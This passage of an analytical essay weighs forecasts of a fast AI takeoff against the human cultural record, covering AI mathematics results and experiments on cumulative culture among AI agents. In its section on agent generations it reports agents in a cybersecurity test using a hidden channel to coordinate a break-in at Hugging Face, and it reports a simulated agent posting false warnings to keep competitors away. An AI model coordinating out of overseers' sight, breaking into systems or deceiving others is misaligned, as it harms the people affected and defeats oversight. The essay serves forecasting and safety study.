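A commenter on Ngo's essay objects that some skills are easier to teach than others. Catching a fish may become teachable long before building a house does, so each skill could become teachable abruptly while the total number of teachable skills rose smoothly. Ngo calls this a good point, but replies that accuracy probably matters more when some skills depend on others. A simple calculation supports him. A learner who gets each step of a ten-step technique right 90 per cent of the time will get the whole technique right only 35 per cent of the time.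 Raising the accuracy of each step to 99 per cent increases that to 90 per cent.

Ngo also sees only a 30 per cent chance that developers will keep finding every simple change that would make AI more useful. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks, the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that no one would have predicted how much culture could do for chimpanzees without having seen culture first.

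The effect of such an oversight depends on how ideas and computing power combine. If one can replace the other, ever cheaper computing will smooth out progress while researchers wait for the next idea. If they multiply each other's effect, an idea found late will be applied with much more computing power and produce a bigger jump. Ngo leans towards the second possibility, though he is very unsure.

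Developers may also select for something other than what they want. They often train a system on whatever they can measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3. Nobody selects for those broader abilities directly, so Christiano's reason for expecting smooth progress does not apply to them.

Another commenter, Rohin, defends Christiano with an example. A physics student who needs abstract algebra for a research project may learn it unusually fast after years of practice with mathematics. The student's algebra improves suddenly but their physics does not, because they were working on physics all along. Rohin thinks developers who select for usefulness will get steady gains in usefulness, even if they are not very clever about it.

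Rohin and Ngo also disagree about a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for any sign of progress towards a technological civilisation. Rohin expects the monkeys to advance much more smoothly than human ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting their progress to be about as abrupt as that of human ancestors.

Ngo gives a 50 per cent chance that a simple change could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will keep finding such changes in AI. A third commenter multiplies the two and concludes that Christiano's argument, if it needs both to be true, has only a 15 per cent chance of succeeding. Multiplying them works only if the two questions are independent, and Ngo says they are closely related. Ngo moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he regards the whole discussion as a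 reply to a rebuttal of one argument for the original claim.

Ngo also gives a reason to expect AI to affect the economy gradually. People can make up for whatever an AI system does badly, so a system can be valuable long before it can do a whole job. An animal in the wild has no such help and may die if it lacks one essential ability. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where people pay for results and notice small improvements, and much weaker for abilities that nobody is testing for.

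### One channel, opened once

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, tries to explain what made the human jump so large. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly start growing much faster than its training had been improving them.

Pope says that in most species, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Humans also pass on information through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, each generation still adds the equivalent of about 120,000 adjustments, while genetic evolution makes one. He concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

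The calculation assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, but nobody knows how the two actually compare. It also implies that rapid cultural progress should be common among animals. By the same reasoning, a species would need to pass on only one part in 1.2 billion of what it learned for its culture to evolve as fast as its genes. Many animals have local traditions and presumably pass on more than that, but only humans have made such rapid progress.

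So humans must have had more than a way to pass on what they learned. Perhaps they copied each other accurately enough for improvements to survive and combine. Or perhaps the decisive step was a particular invention, such as a language that let people explain things they could not demonstrate. In that case, humans' rapid advance depended on a discovery as well as on preserving learning that had previously been wasted, and a comparable discovery in AI is harder to rule out.

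Pope argues that AI developers have no such backlog. They put most of their computing power into a single large model, rather than training millions of tiny models and deleting each one before it can pass anything on. Although each new model starts from scratch, it uses several times as much computing power as the last, so reusing the old training would help only a little. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used 11 per cent as much as the newest.

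This addresses what is wasted in training, but not what is wasted when models are used. A language model that works out a difficult problem for one person does not normally remember the solution when it helps the next, so the solution is lost much like the discoveries of an animal that dies without passing them on. The loss may be small if most of what models work out is trivial or already written down, but we can't determine that from the history of apes.

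Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems came to contribute more than humans to AI research, or if they gathered new training data for themselves, perhaps by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human transition, because neither would suddenly introduce a form of learning many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Researchers could also study both in existing systems before the stakes became too high. He objects to treating human evolution as evidence that a sudden leap in every kind of ability is the default.

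The cultural intelligence hypothesis suggests another difference between chimpanzees and AI, which is how much culture each had to learn from. Chimpanzees had no large stock of it, so being better at learning from others would have gained them little, and because they were poor at it, the stock never grew. Human ancestors broke out of this cycle. Language models never faced it, because they had an enormous body of human writing to learn from at the start. Better use of that writing has always made models more useful, so developers have had good reason to improve it step by step.

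That is a good reason to expect that AI won't repeat the human story exactly. AI could still advance suddenly, because with so much knowledge already stored, a model that quickly became much better at using it would gain a lot at once.

### Intelligence without culture

The philosopher Neil Levy draws a more comforting conclusion from the cultural account. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), he expects machines to become much more intelligent than people this century, but doubts that this alone would put humans at their mercy.

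Like Henrich, he cites the Burke and Wills expedition, and he adds a case that allows a better comparison. In 1846, two well-equipped British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and every member of the expedition died. About half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters on the same island because the local Netsilik Inuit taught him many of the skills he needed.

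He also describes an experiment in which an adult used a rake with the tines pointing down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who had watched this turned the rake over and did better, while children tended to copy the adult. Levy suggests that, for a species that depends on inherited techniques, copying must usually work better than trying to be clever.

So a machine that relied on processing power alone might be very intelligent without being very powerful. But Levy concedes that greater intelligence might serve machines better than it serves people, because machines would lack the biases and trade-offs of a human mind. He also sees nothing to stop machines from acquiring culture. If they did, he argues, they would have a reason to want humans to flourish, because groups reason better when their members think differently, and humans would add to that variety.

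Levy makes a good case that intelligence needs culture, but doesn't show that culture would keep humans safe. The first part of Levy's case is out of date, because today's leading models start by learning from human writing, so developers are not building machines without culture. The second part depends on the claim that machines couldn't find enough variety among themselves. Even if they did value human contributions, they might need only a few people, or only the records that people had left behind.

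### Thresholds and copies

The belief that culture made humans powerful can also support predictions of a fast takeoff. Cultural systems have thresholds too, like the one Henrich's imaginary butterflies cross when each has three friends instead of two. A group of AI agents might exchange notes for years without much benefit, then improve rapidly once they understood one another's notes a little better, and tests of individual agents alone would give no warning of this.

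The obvious reply is that no other species could build up knowledge when human ancestors began to do so, whereas AI agents would join an economy in which people already do. If AI agents were only slightly faster at it than people, they would mostly help that economy grow. They would need a large advantage to leave humanity far behind.

Copying could supply one. People spend decades becoming experts, and most of what they know is lost when they die. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. In the formula for the survival of a skill, *f* is then 100 per cent and the chain of copies never has to end. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles within months comes largely from this advantage and doesn't require any mind to be smarter than a human.

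Copying a model also has limits. A thousand copies start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, whereas the collective brain that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe needs people who think differently from one another. Researchers have to measure how much many agents improve on one good model.

Fast thinkers may also have to wait for slow experiments. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for time on a telescope. Progress in theoretical mathematics, by contrast, depends almost entirely on how fast people can think. Pope similarly doubts that an AI could become competent in a new field just by refining what it already had, without gathering any training data from that field. A takeoff could therefore be very quick in mathematics and software and much slower in medicine.

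### Does it matter which history is true?

Someone could reasonably object that the forecast doesn't depend on why humans became powerful. Narrow birth canals, short lives and slow speech limited human evolution, but they don't limit AI. Machines could become powerful in a different way, whether humans owed their success to cleverness or to culture.

This is right about what AI could eventually achieve. A forecast based on copying, speed and AI research done by AI can leave out chimpanzees. But if people cite the human case as evidence of a coming jump, its explanation matters, because the explanation affects what kind of change in AI could bring a similar jump.

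The explanation for how humans became powerful also affects which warning signs to look for in AI. If the cause was better brains, the sign would be a new training method or design that made a single model much more capable. If it was culture, the sign would be an improvement in how agents remember, teach or check what they learn from one another, perhaps with no new model at all. Someone who is sure of one explanation may watch for only one of these signs.

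### Measuring AI directly

Forecasters in 2008 had to rely on analogies because there was so little general-purpose AI to measure. Now they can measure progress from one model to the next. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, it grows about seventeenfold in a year, and at the slower rate, less than fourfold.

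These rates are imprecise. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time closer to four months, using a stricter standard that requires a model to complete a task 80 per cent of the time.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

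These figures show very fast progress that has sped up once, rather than one sudden leap from feeble to overwhelming. So far they fit Christiano's expectation better than the argument from chimpanzees. They also deserve more weight than that argument in any forecast for the next year or two, because they describe AI systems directly and don't require guessing how many months of AI progress correspond to a million years of evolution.

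They have serious gaps, though. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best model on its chart had already reached that length. A sudden jump beyond that point might look like steady progress. Epoch's points are units on a statistical scale, so equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in what AI can do in the world. Trends among systems that still depend on human researchers also cannot show what would happen once they no longer did.

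So the human case has a smaller role, as one example of what can happen once individuals build on one another's discoveries. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index mainly test how well a model does tasks set by someone else. If the next big gain comes from agents that keep and share what they learn, it might not appear in either measure until it is well under way.

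## Are AI models limited to what human culture has already produced?

A language model learns from what people have written. If it can only rearrange that material, AI should catch up with human knowledge and then slow down, as the culture overhang argument predicts. If it can add to the material, it can go beyond what people already know. For years people argued about this mostly on theoretical grounds, but there is now direct evidence, because in 2026 AI models began to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

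### From imitation to success

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, which they call pretraining, the model goes through an enormous amount of text and practises predicting the next word. Suppose that a passage on cassava begins "After grating the roots, leave them to". The model gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the word that the author actually wrote a probability of *p*, its error is

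−log *p*

The error is about 0.7 when the model gives the actual next word a probability of 50 per cent, and about 4.6 when it gives 1 per cent. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the error slightly smaller, and repeats this for trillions of words. The model never handles or tastes cassava, but it can't predict cassava recipes well without learning something about how people process the root. The same goes for proofs and legal arguments. Pretraining is therefore a kind of social learning, in which the model learns to predict what a person would have written, whether or not it is correct.

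The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs, the model gets no credit for resembling a human author, so it can score well with an unfamiliar method as long as the method works.

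Reinforcement learning could take a model beyond imitation, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model without useful knowledge has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem. In 1,000 attempts it will almost certainly fail every time, so there is nothing to reinforce. If pretraining on human textbooks raises the chance to one in 100, the same number of attempts will produce about ten successes to learn from. So even a model that ends up with its own methods may have needed knowledge passed on by people to start developing them.

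### Libraries, markets and language models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are the latest in a long line of inventions that let people use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. Writing and print pass information on, while markets and bureaucracies condense it. A price sums up more about supply and demand than any trader could know, though it loses most of the detail. A language model condenses text in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly drawing on what millions of earlier letter writers wrote.

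Farrell and colleagues contrast language models with people and other animals, which act on a changing world, build a picture of how it works, revise that picture as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Culture depends on these abilities, because imitation is only useful if somebody innovates. In their view, language models have no conception of truth and falsity, and more data and computing power will not give them one. They expect the models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not find things out for itself, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from doing so as people do.

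On his website, Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still treats it as a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making.

Developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik had already tested part of this idea with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They gave the same problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. The researchers asked some questions about which objects go together and others about which would do the job.

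| | Chose the usual companion | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model) | 60% | 9% |

Gopnik's group concluded that the models imitated well but innovated poorly. Even then, the results only weakly supported a permanent limit, because GPT-4 scored just nine points below the children and 67 points above the older model. All of these models are now several generations out of date.

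### Learning without human games

Board games gave an early sign that a machine could go beyond human examples. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, learned from records of human games of Go and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 37th move of one game as an example of a strategy "alien" to human culture. DeepMind said the program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. The estimate came from the part of AlphaGo that had learned to imitate people, but the program played the move because its search rated it as stronger.

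AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, began with random moves instead of human games. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising each legal move was and who was likely to win. The program used these estimates to search about 1,600 simulated continuations, and it usually chose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, training moved the network's estimates closer to the search's choices and the game's result, which improved later searches.

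After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver's team also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to master "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the strongest existing programs at both.

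For these games, then, human examples were unnecessary, and practice worked better. But the programs got quick and clear results, which manioc cooks lack. People had also given them the exact rules, so they could work out what any move would lead to without playing it in the real world. And because each program played itself, it always had an opponent of about its own strength.

Mathematics falls between playing board games and processing manioc. It has no opponent and no rule for deciding which theorems are worth proving, but it has an unusually reliable way to check answers.

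### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, catalogues online. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was useful, but it was exactly what Shalizi means by information retrieval.

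*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems on his site, choosing only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access, but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Only a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, counted as a solution.

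A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

One of the five is from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős believed that, for *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and the best construction people had found brought it down to about 0.22. Astra proved Erdős wrong by showing that the fraction can be as close to zero as one likes, though its proof doesn't show how many numbers this takes.

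Another is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which is roughly that any network of points and lines with enough lines must contain every branching pattern of a given size. In its proof, Astra considers all possible orderings of the points, counts certain arrangements in two ways and compares the totals. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

In October OpenAI published far more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or one for every 17 problems the model attempted. Epoch AI's tracking page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as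 solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release.

Other people have confirmed only some of this. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42 per cent of the results. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the problem mathematicians care about. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had done this for the whole release. Experts have to check the remaining results by reading them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated one and affected two related ones. The company also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

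One of the best-supported and most surprising results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The model's 199-page paper excludes all zeros with a real part above 7/8. A separate check has reproduced the accompanying Lean proof, and the Lean statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for a mismatch between it and the paper's claim.

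It is harder to establish how the model worked. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat claims like OpenAI's as unverified until they can use the model themselves. The smaller test by Adamczewski and Bloom is better evidence of what a model can do on its own, because they chose the problems in advance and reported the failures.

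### Does a new proof go beyond culture?

A sceptic can accept all these proofs and still say that the models have not gone beyond human culture, because they learned their methods from it. Counting the same thing in two ways, for example, is one of the first techniques combinatorics students learn. According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new "sieve", a tool for estimating how many numbers pass a series of tests. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

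But by this standard, hardly any human discovery would count either, since mathematicians also learn nearly all their methods from one another. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that independent researchers often make the same discovery at almost the same time, and that the published literature makes these coincidences partly predictable. Culture guides people's search for ideas, too.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes a possible case of people and AI converging. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours that an AI had proved one of the biggest conjectures in their field. This suggests that the AI was working on ideas people were already close to. The timing is poor evidence that people and AI would have reached their results at the same moment, because the rumours explain the hurry.

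The models' proofs were missing from the human record, and in some cases people had searched for them for decades with the relevant methods available. So models can produce knowledge that human culture did not contain. It is still uncertain whether they can invent methods that people would have taken generations to find, and mathematicians will have to study the proofs to find out.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the choice of questions. People supplied the problems in these tests. Erdős was as famous for the problems he posed as for the theorems he proved, and Bloom decided which of the problems mattered. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to work out what the crucial intermediate results should be than to prove them. Even when given a problem, a model must find intermediate steps, so it does some of the work Litt describes, but opening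 a new field takes much more than that.

A proof also adds little to human culture if nobody can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Bloom made more progress with Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture. While trying to understand it, he recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

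Farrell and colleagues suggested that large models might find connections no individual had seen, and much of the new mathematics looks like that. Their comparison with libraries and markets fits less well. The model worked on an unsolved problem for 15 hours, abandoned approaches that failed and finished with a valid proof, which a library catalogue doesn't do. Lean checked whether the proof was valid, but human mathematicians also rely on others to find their mistakes. The solutions to these problems could not have been in the training data, yet the model solved some of them.

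### Could AI do without the human record?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that human brains are proof that intelligence doesn't need an existing body of knowledge. Our ancestors once had no language, mathematics or science, and over many generations they invented all three without any training data. Byrnes argued that a machine that learned the way the brain does could do the same. He doubts that today's language models learn this way, so his argument is about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

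Humans started without a cultural record, but no single brain invented language or science. The deaths of the explorers Burke and Wills show how badly capable adults can fare without the right inherited knowledge.

In Nicaragua, new schools brought deaf children together from the late 1970s. Most of them had only the gestures they used with their families, but together they created a new sign language. They had no existing sign language to copy, which supports Byrnes's view. However, they needed one another to create it, and the psychologist Ann Senghas found that younger children who joined later made it more systematic.

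A population of brain-like AIs might well build up a culture from nothing, but they would do it through cultural evolution. Byrnes could reply that fast, long-lived machines would need far less time than humans did. That is plausible for mathematics, but in chemistry or medicine they would have to repeat the slow experiments that human knowledge depends on.

In practice, nobody would build a machine that learns like a brain and then withhold the human record from it. The argument matters mainly as evidence against the idea that this record limits every kind of AI. It has little bearing on what will happen by 2030 unless someone first discovers how to build such a machine.

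### Where nobody can check quickly

Success at mathematics may not carry over to fields where answers take years to test. But within mathematics, models do not depend entirely on automatic checking. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which expert referees read ordinary written solutions to ten research problems whose answers had never been published. Four AI systems took part in its second round, and for seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade. A test that requires proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, may understate what models can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI proof about distances between points, which took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

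Some of these skills should be useful in other fields. A model that has learned to look for counterexamples and abandon a failing approach may also reason better about medicine or law. But better reasoning can't supply facts that nobody has observed. Slow results also hold back training, because reinforcement learning needs a score after each attempt, and a score that arrives ten years later is of little use.

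Human culture therefore probably limits AI more in some fields than in others. The prediction that AI will stall once it has used up the human record has already failed in mathematics, and it is weak for software, where AI can often test its own work. It remains plausible for questions about how to raise children or run a country, where people disagree even about what counts as success. On these questions, a model may have little better to rely on than the practices people have tried and kept.

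Even mathematics becomes riskier when results build on one another faster than people can check them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, does not match the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen, who led the study that found this, thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution. A 62-page proof in the October release is more worrying. It claims that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues say the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and that nobody had confirmed either of them.

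## Can AI agents build up knowledge across generations of their own?

The new proofs show that AI can add to what people know, but not whether agents can build on what other agents have found. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights (the numbers inside it) before they release it, so what an agent works out on one job is unavailable on the next unless someone keeps a record.

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Starting from Pope's argument about takeoff, Patel said that humans took tens of thousands of years to build up shared knowledge, whereas AI developers can skip that process because they can train a new model on the same texts as the last one, or on the last one's output.

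Karpathy agreed only in part. He said language models "don't really have culture right now", meaning a written record of their own, and he thought this was holding them back. Such a record could start as a giant scratchpad that a model edits as it works, and a model might even write a book for other models. But he doubted that the models of the time were ready. Although they had perfect memories and could pass PhD-level quizzes, he compared them to "savant kids" who don't really know what they are doing.

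Agents have since set up a shared record without anyone planning it. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a hidden channel in a shared store of software. They turned it into a message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That goes beyond anything Karpathy had seen, but a message board is not yet cumulative culture, because the notes agents leave may not help those that come later.

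### What would count as cumulative culture

To meet the standard that applies to humans, later AI agents must use what earlier agents left behind to do better than any of them could have done alone.

Later agents can outperform earlier ones without learning from them. If the later agents run on a better model, the improvement may come entirely from that model's training. If they are exact copies of a successful agent, they already have its skills when they start.

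More computing time can also look like culture. Suppose that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a certain problem. If 100 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100

or about 63 per cent. Now suppose that the 100 agents work one after another, each reading the notes of those before it, and the eightieth solves the problem. It is tempting to credit the notes, but they may have contributed nothing.

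A fair test would therefore run new agents on the same model, give each the same computing budget, and show the record to only some of them. It would compare the whole series with isolated agents given the same total computing time. It would also check whether the advantage grows as more generations add to the record, because one successful handover shows only that an agent can follow instructions.

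Some early work used agents that learn by reinforcement, without language. *Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cook and colleagues, along with related research, as showing that culture can accumulate in artificial learners. Language-model agents can also leave written explanations for their successors, which makes the comparison with human culture closer.

### A world where agents die

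*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world that researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built for such agents. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents use energy at every step and eat to regain it. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce offspring, which inherit a slightly altered version of its personality traits. When an agent dies, what it learned is lost unless it told its neighbours or wrote it down.

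Agents can write texts of up to a few hundred words and leave them on the grid, where others can read, change, take or destroy them. In one run, an agent put up path markers that other agents later used to find their way and gather food.

In the standard version, food is scarce, and each agent sees only the current step and a short note it has written to itself. The researchers varied the conditions and ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run. The table gives averages for six of the eight versions.

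| Version | Difference from the standard version | Length of run (steps) | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No motivation | Instructions cover only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plenty of food, and long memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | Instructions encourage creativity and innovation | 108 | 9.6 |
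| Inert | Agents can write texts but can't read or use them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Accumulation failed in several ways. The creative agents wrote a great deal but neglected to eat or reproduce, so their populations died out after little more than one lifetime. Agents with longer memories also died out sooner, and the researchers suspect these agents had too much to process. When food was plentiful, agents fought more over territory. They also wrote more texts that were highly original, but rarely built systematically on earlier ones.

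The researchers base their case for cumulative culture mainly on the standard version. They had two of Anthropic's Claude models read the records of each run and judge which earlier texts had influenced each new one. The longest chains of influence averaged 175 links in the standard version and 102 in the abundant one. One chain began with agents' notes on their first meetings and led to a formal protocol for sharing energy, then to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food.

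But the texts in a long chain don't necessarily improve. Standard runs also lasted four times as long as abundant ones, which gave chains more time to grow. Going by the averages, the longest chains grew less than half as fast per step in the standard version as in the abundant one. The researchers also measured how complex the texts were, for example in vocabulary and sentence structure. Standard texts scored 0.68 and inert ones 0.60, as one would expect if reading earlier texts helped. But the creative populations scored highest, at 0.73, and they had hardly any later generations.

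Survival time is the closest thing to a measure of success, and the populations that couldn't read one another's texts survived longest. The researchers think these agents coped better because they had less to process. Some of what the others read was also false. One agent posted a warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep competitors away. The experiment is good evidence that agents will reuse and revise written material over many generations, but it gives little reason to think the later agents were more capable.

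### Devices that have to work

An experiment at MIT by Pal, Wang and Buehler comes closer to measuring capability. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a short summary of their research, hundreds of initially identical agents share a simulated world with a supply of materials. The agents design devices and write the programs that control them. The researchers then remove the agents and expose the devices to disturbances the agents never saw. The simulator determines whether a device works, so an agent can't score well by describing an impressive one.

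Knowledge accumulated partly because agents could read and rerun programs that others had written. This transmits knowledge more reliably than most human teaching, because a program runs the same way for whoever uses it. Agents can still change the program on purpose. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing device, not when another agent sent it a message.

The researchers compared these societies with a demanding baseline in which many agents search in isolation and only the best result counts. This guards against crediting culture for gains that come from making more attempts. The societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but the isolated agents' best device remained competitive with theirs.

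The MIT researchers conclude that interaction is most valuable for "building and maintaining a technological ecology" (quoted in Downes 2026). That makes sense because one lucky agent can set a record, but sustaining a whole range of devices takes agents that repair and adapt what others have built. Envisioning adds that explicit cultural mechanisms increased collaboration, but their practical benefits depended on the outcome and the timescale.

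The comparison with isolated agents can't by itself separate the benefit of inheriting earlier work from the benefit of working side by side. Still, if most reuse began with existing devices, inheritance probably contributed substantially to the advantage. This is better evidence of cumulative culture among agents than chains of influence between texts, because what the agents passed on had to work.

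### Can there be culture without death?

Liu objects that machine populations lack the conditions that shape human culture. People die and take unwritten skills with them, and children are born knowing nothing, so each generation has to pass on what it knows. Teaching, inheritance and tradition are ways of doing this. When developers copy a model, no knowledge is lost and the copy doesn't need to be taught, so Liu regards this as replication, not culture.

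Programmers have simulated death for decades, as Liu acknowledges. But someone outside the simulation can always restore a saved copy, which nobody can do for a human being.

Liu tested part of the argument with simple learning agents that try to match a hidden string of zeros and ones by making small changes. When an agent dies, a successor takes its place, in one of three versions of the experiment:

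- With copying, the successor receives the dead agent's skill intact.
- With loss, the skill disappears, and the successor can read only what earlier agents put in a shared store of limited capacity.
- With no succession, the successor starts from nothing.

The populations improved over the generations in the versions with copying and with loss, but levelled off in the version with no succession. Liu then gave only the shared store to a new group of agents. These newcomers scored about 0.93 with the store from the loss version, but 0.50, the same as guessing, with the store from the copying version. The copied agents themselves had scored about 0.93.

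This result is less dramatic than it looks. Liu designed the agents in the copying version to put nothing in the store, so later agents had nothing there to learn from. Liu accepts that the contrast comes from the structure of the experiment. In a further version, agents could evolve the habit of recording what they knew, though doing so put them at some disadvantage. They mostly didn't evolve it, even when death destroyed their skills, since a newcomer could usually work the answer out again. Recording had a weak advantage at one level of difficulty, where the task was too hard to relearn within a lifetime, but none at a neighbouring level.

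Knowledge that would die with its owner survives only if someone records it, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. Christiano made a similar point about chimpanzees, arguing that an individual would have gained little from spreading knowledge. AI developers can avoid this problem more easily than evolution could, by instructing agents to keep notes.

One reply to Liu is that culture matters because of what it enables people to do, regardless of why they began passing it on. People who lived forever would still benefit from a library, since none of them would have time to discover everything in it. If new agents do better with a record than without one, and the record improves over the generations, it doesn't matter whether its writers are dead. This reply seems right for questions about what AI will be able to do. But Liu is mainly interested in obligation, trust and the meaning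 of inheritance, where mortality may well matter for its own sake.

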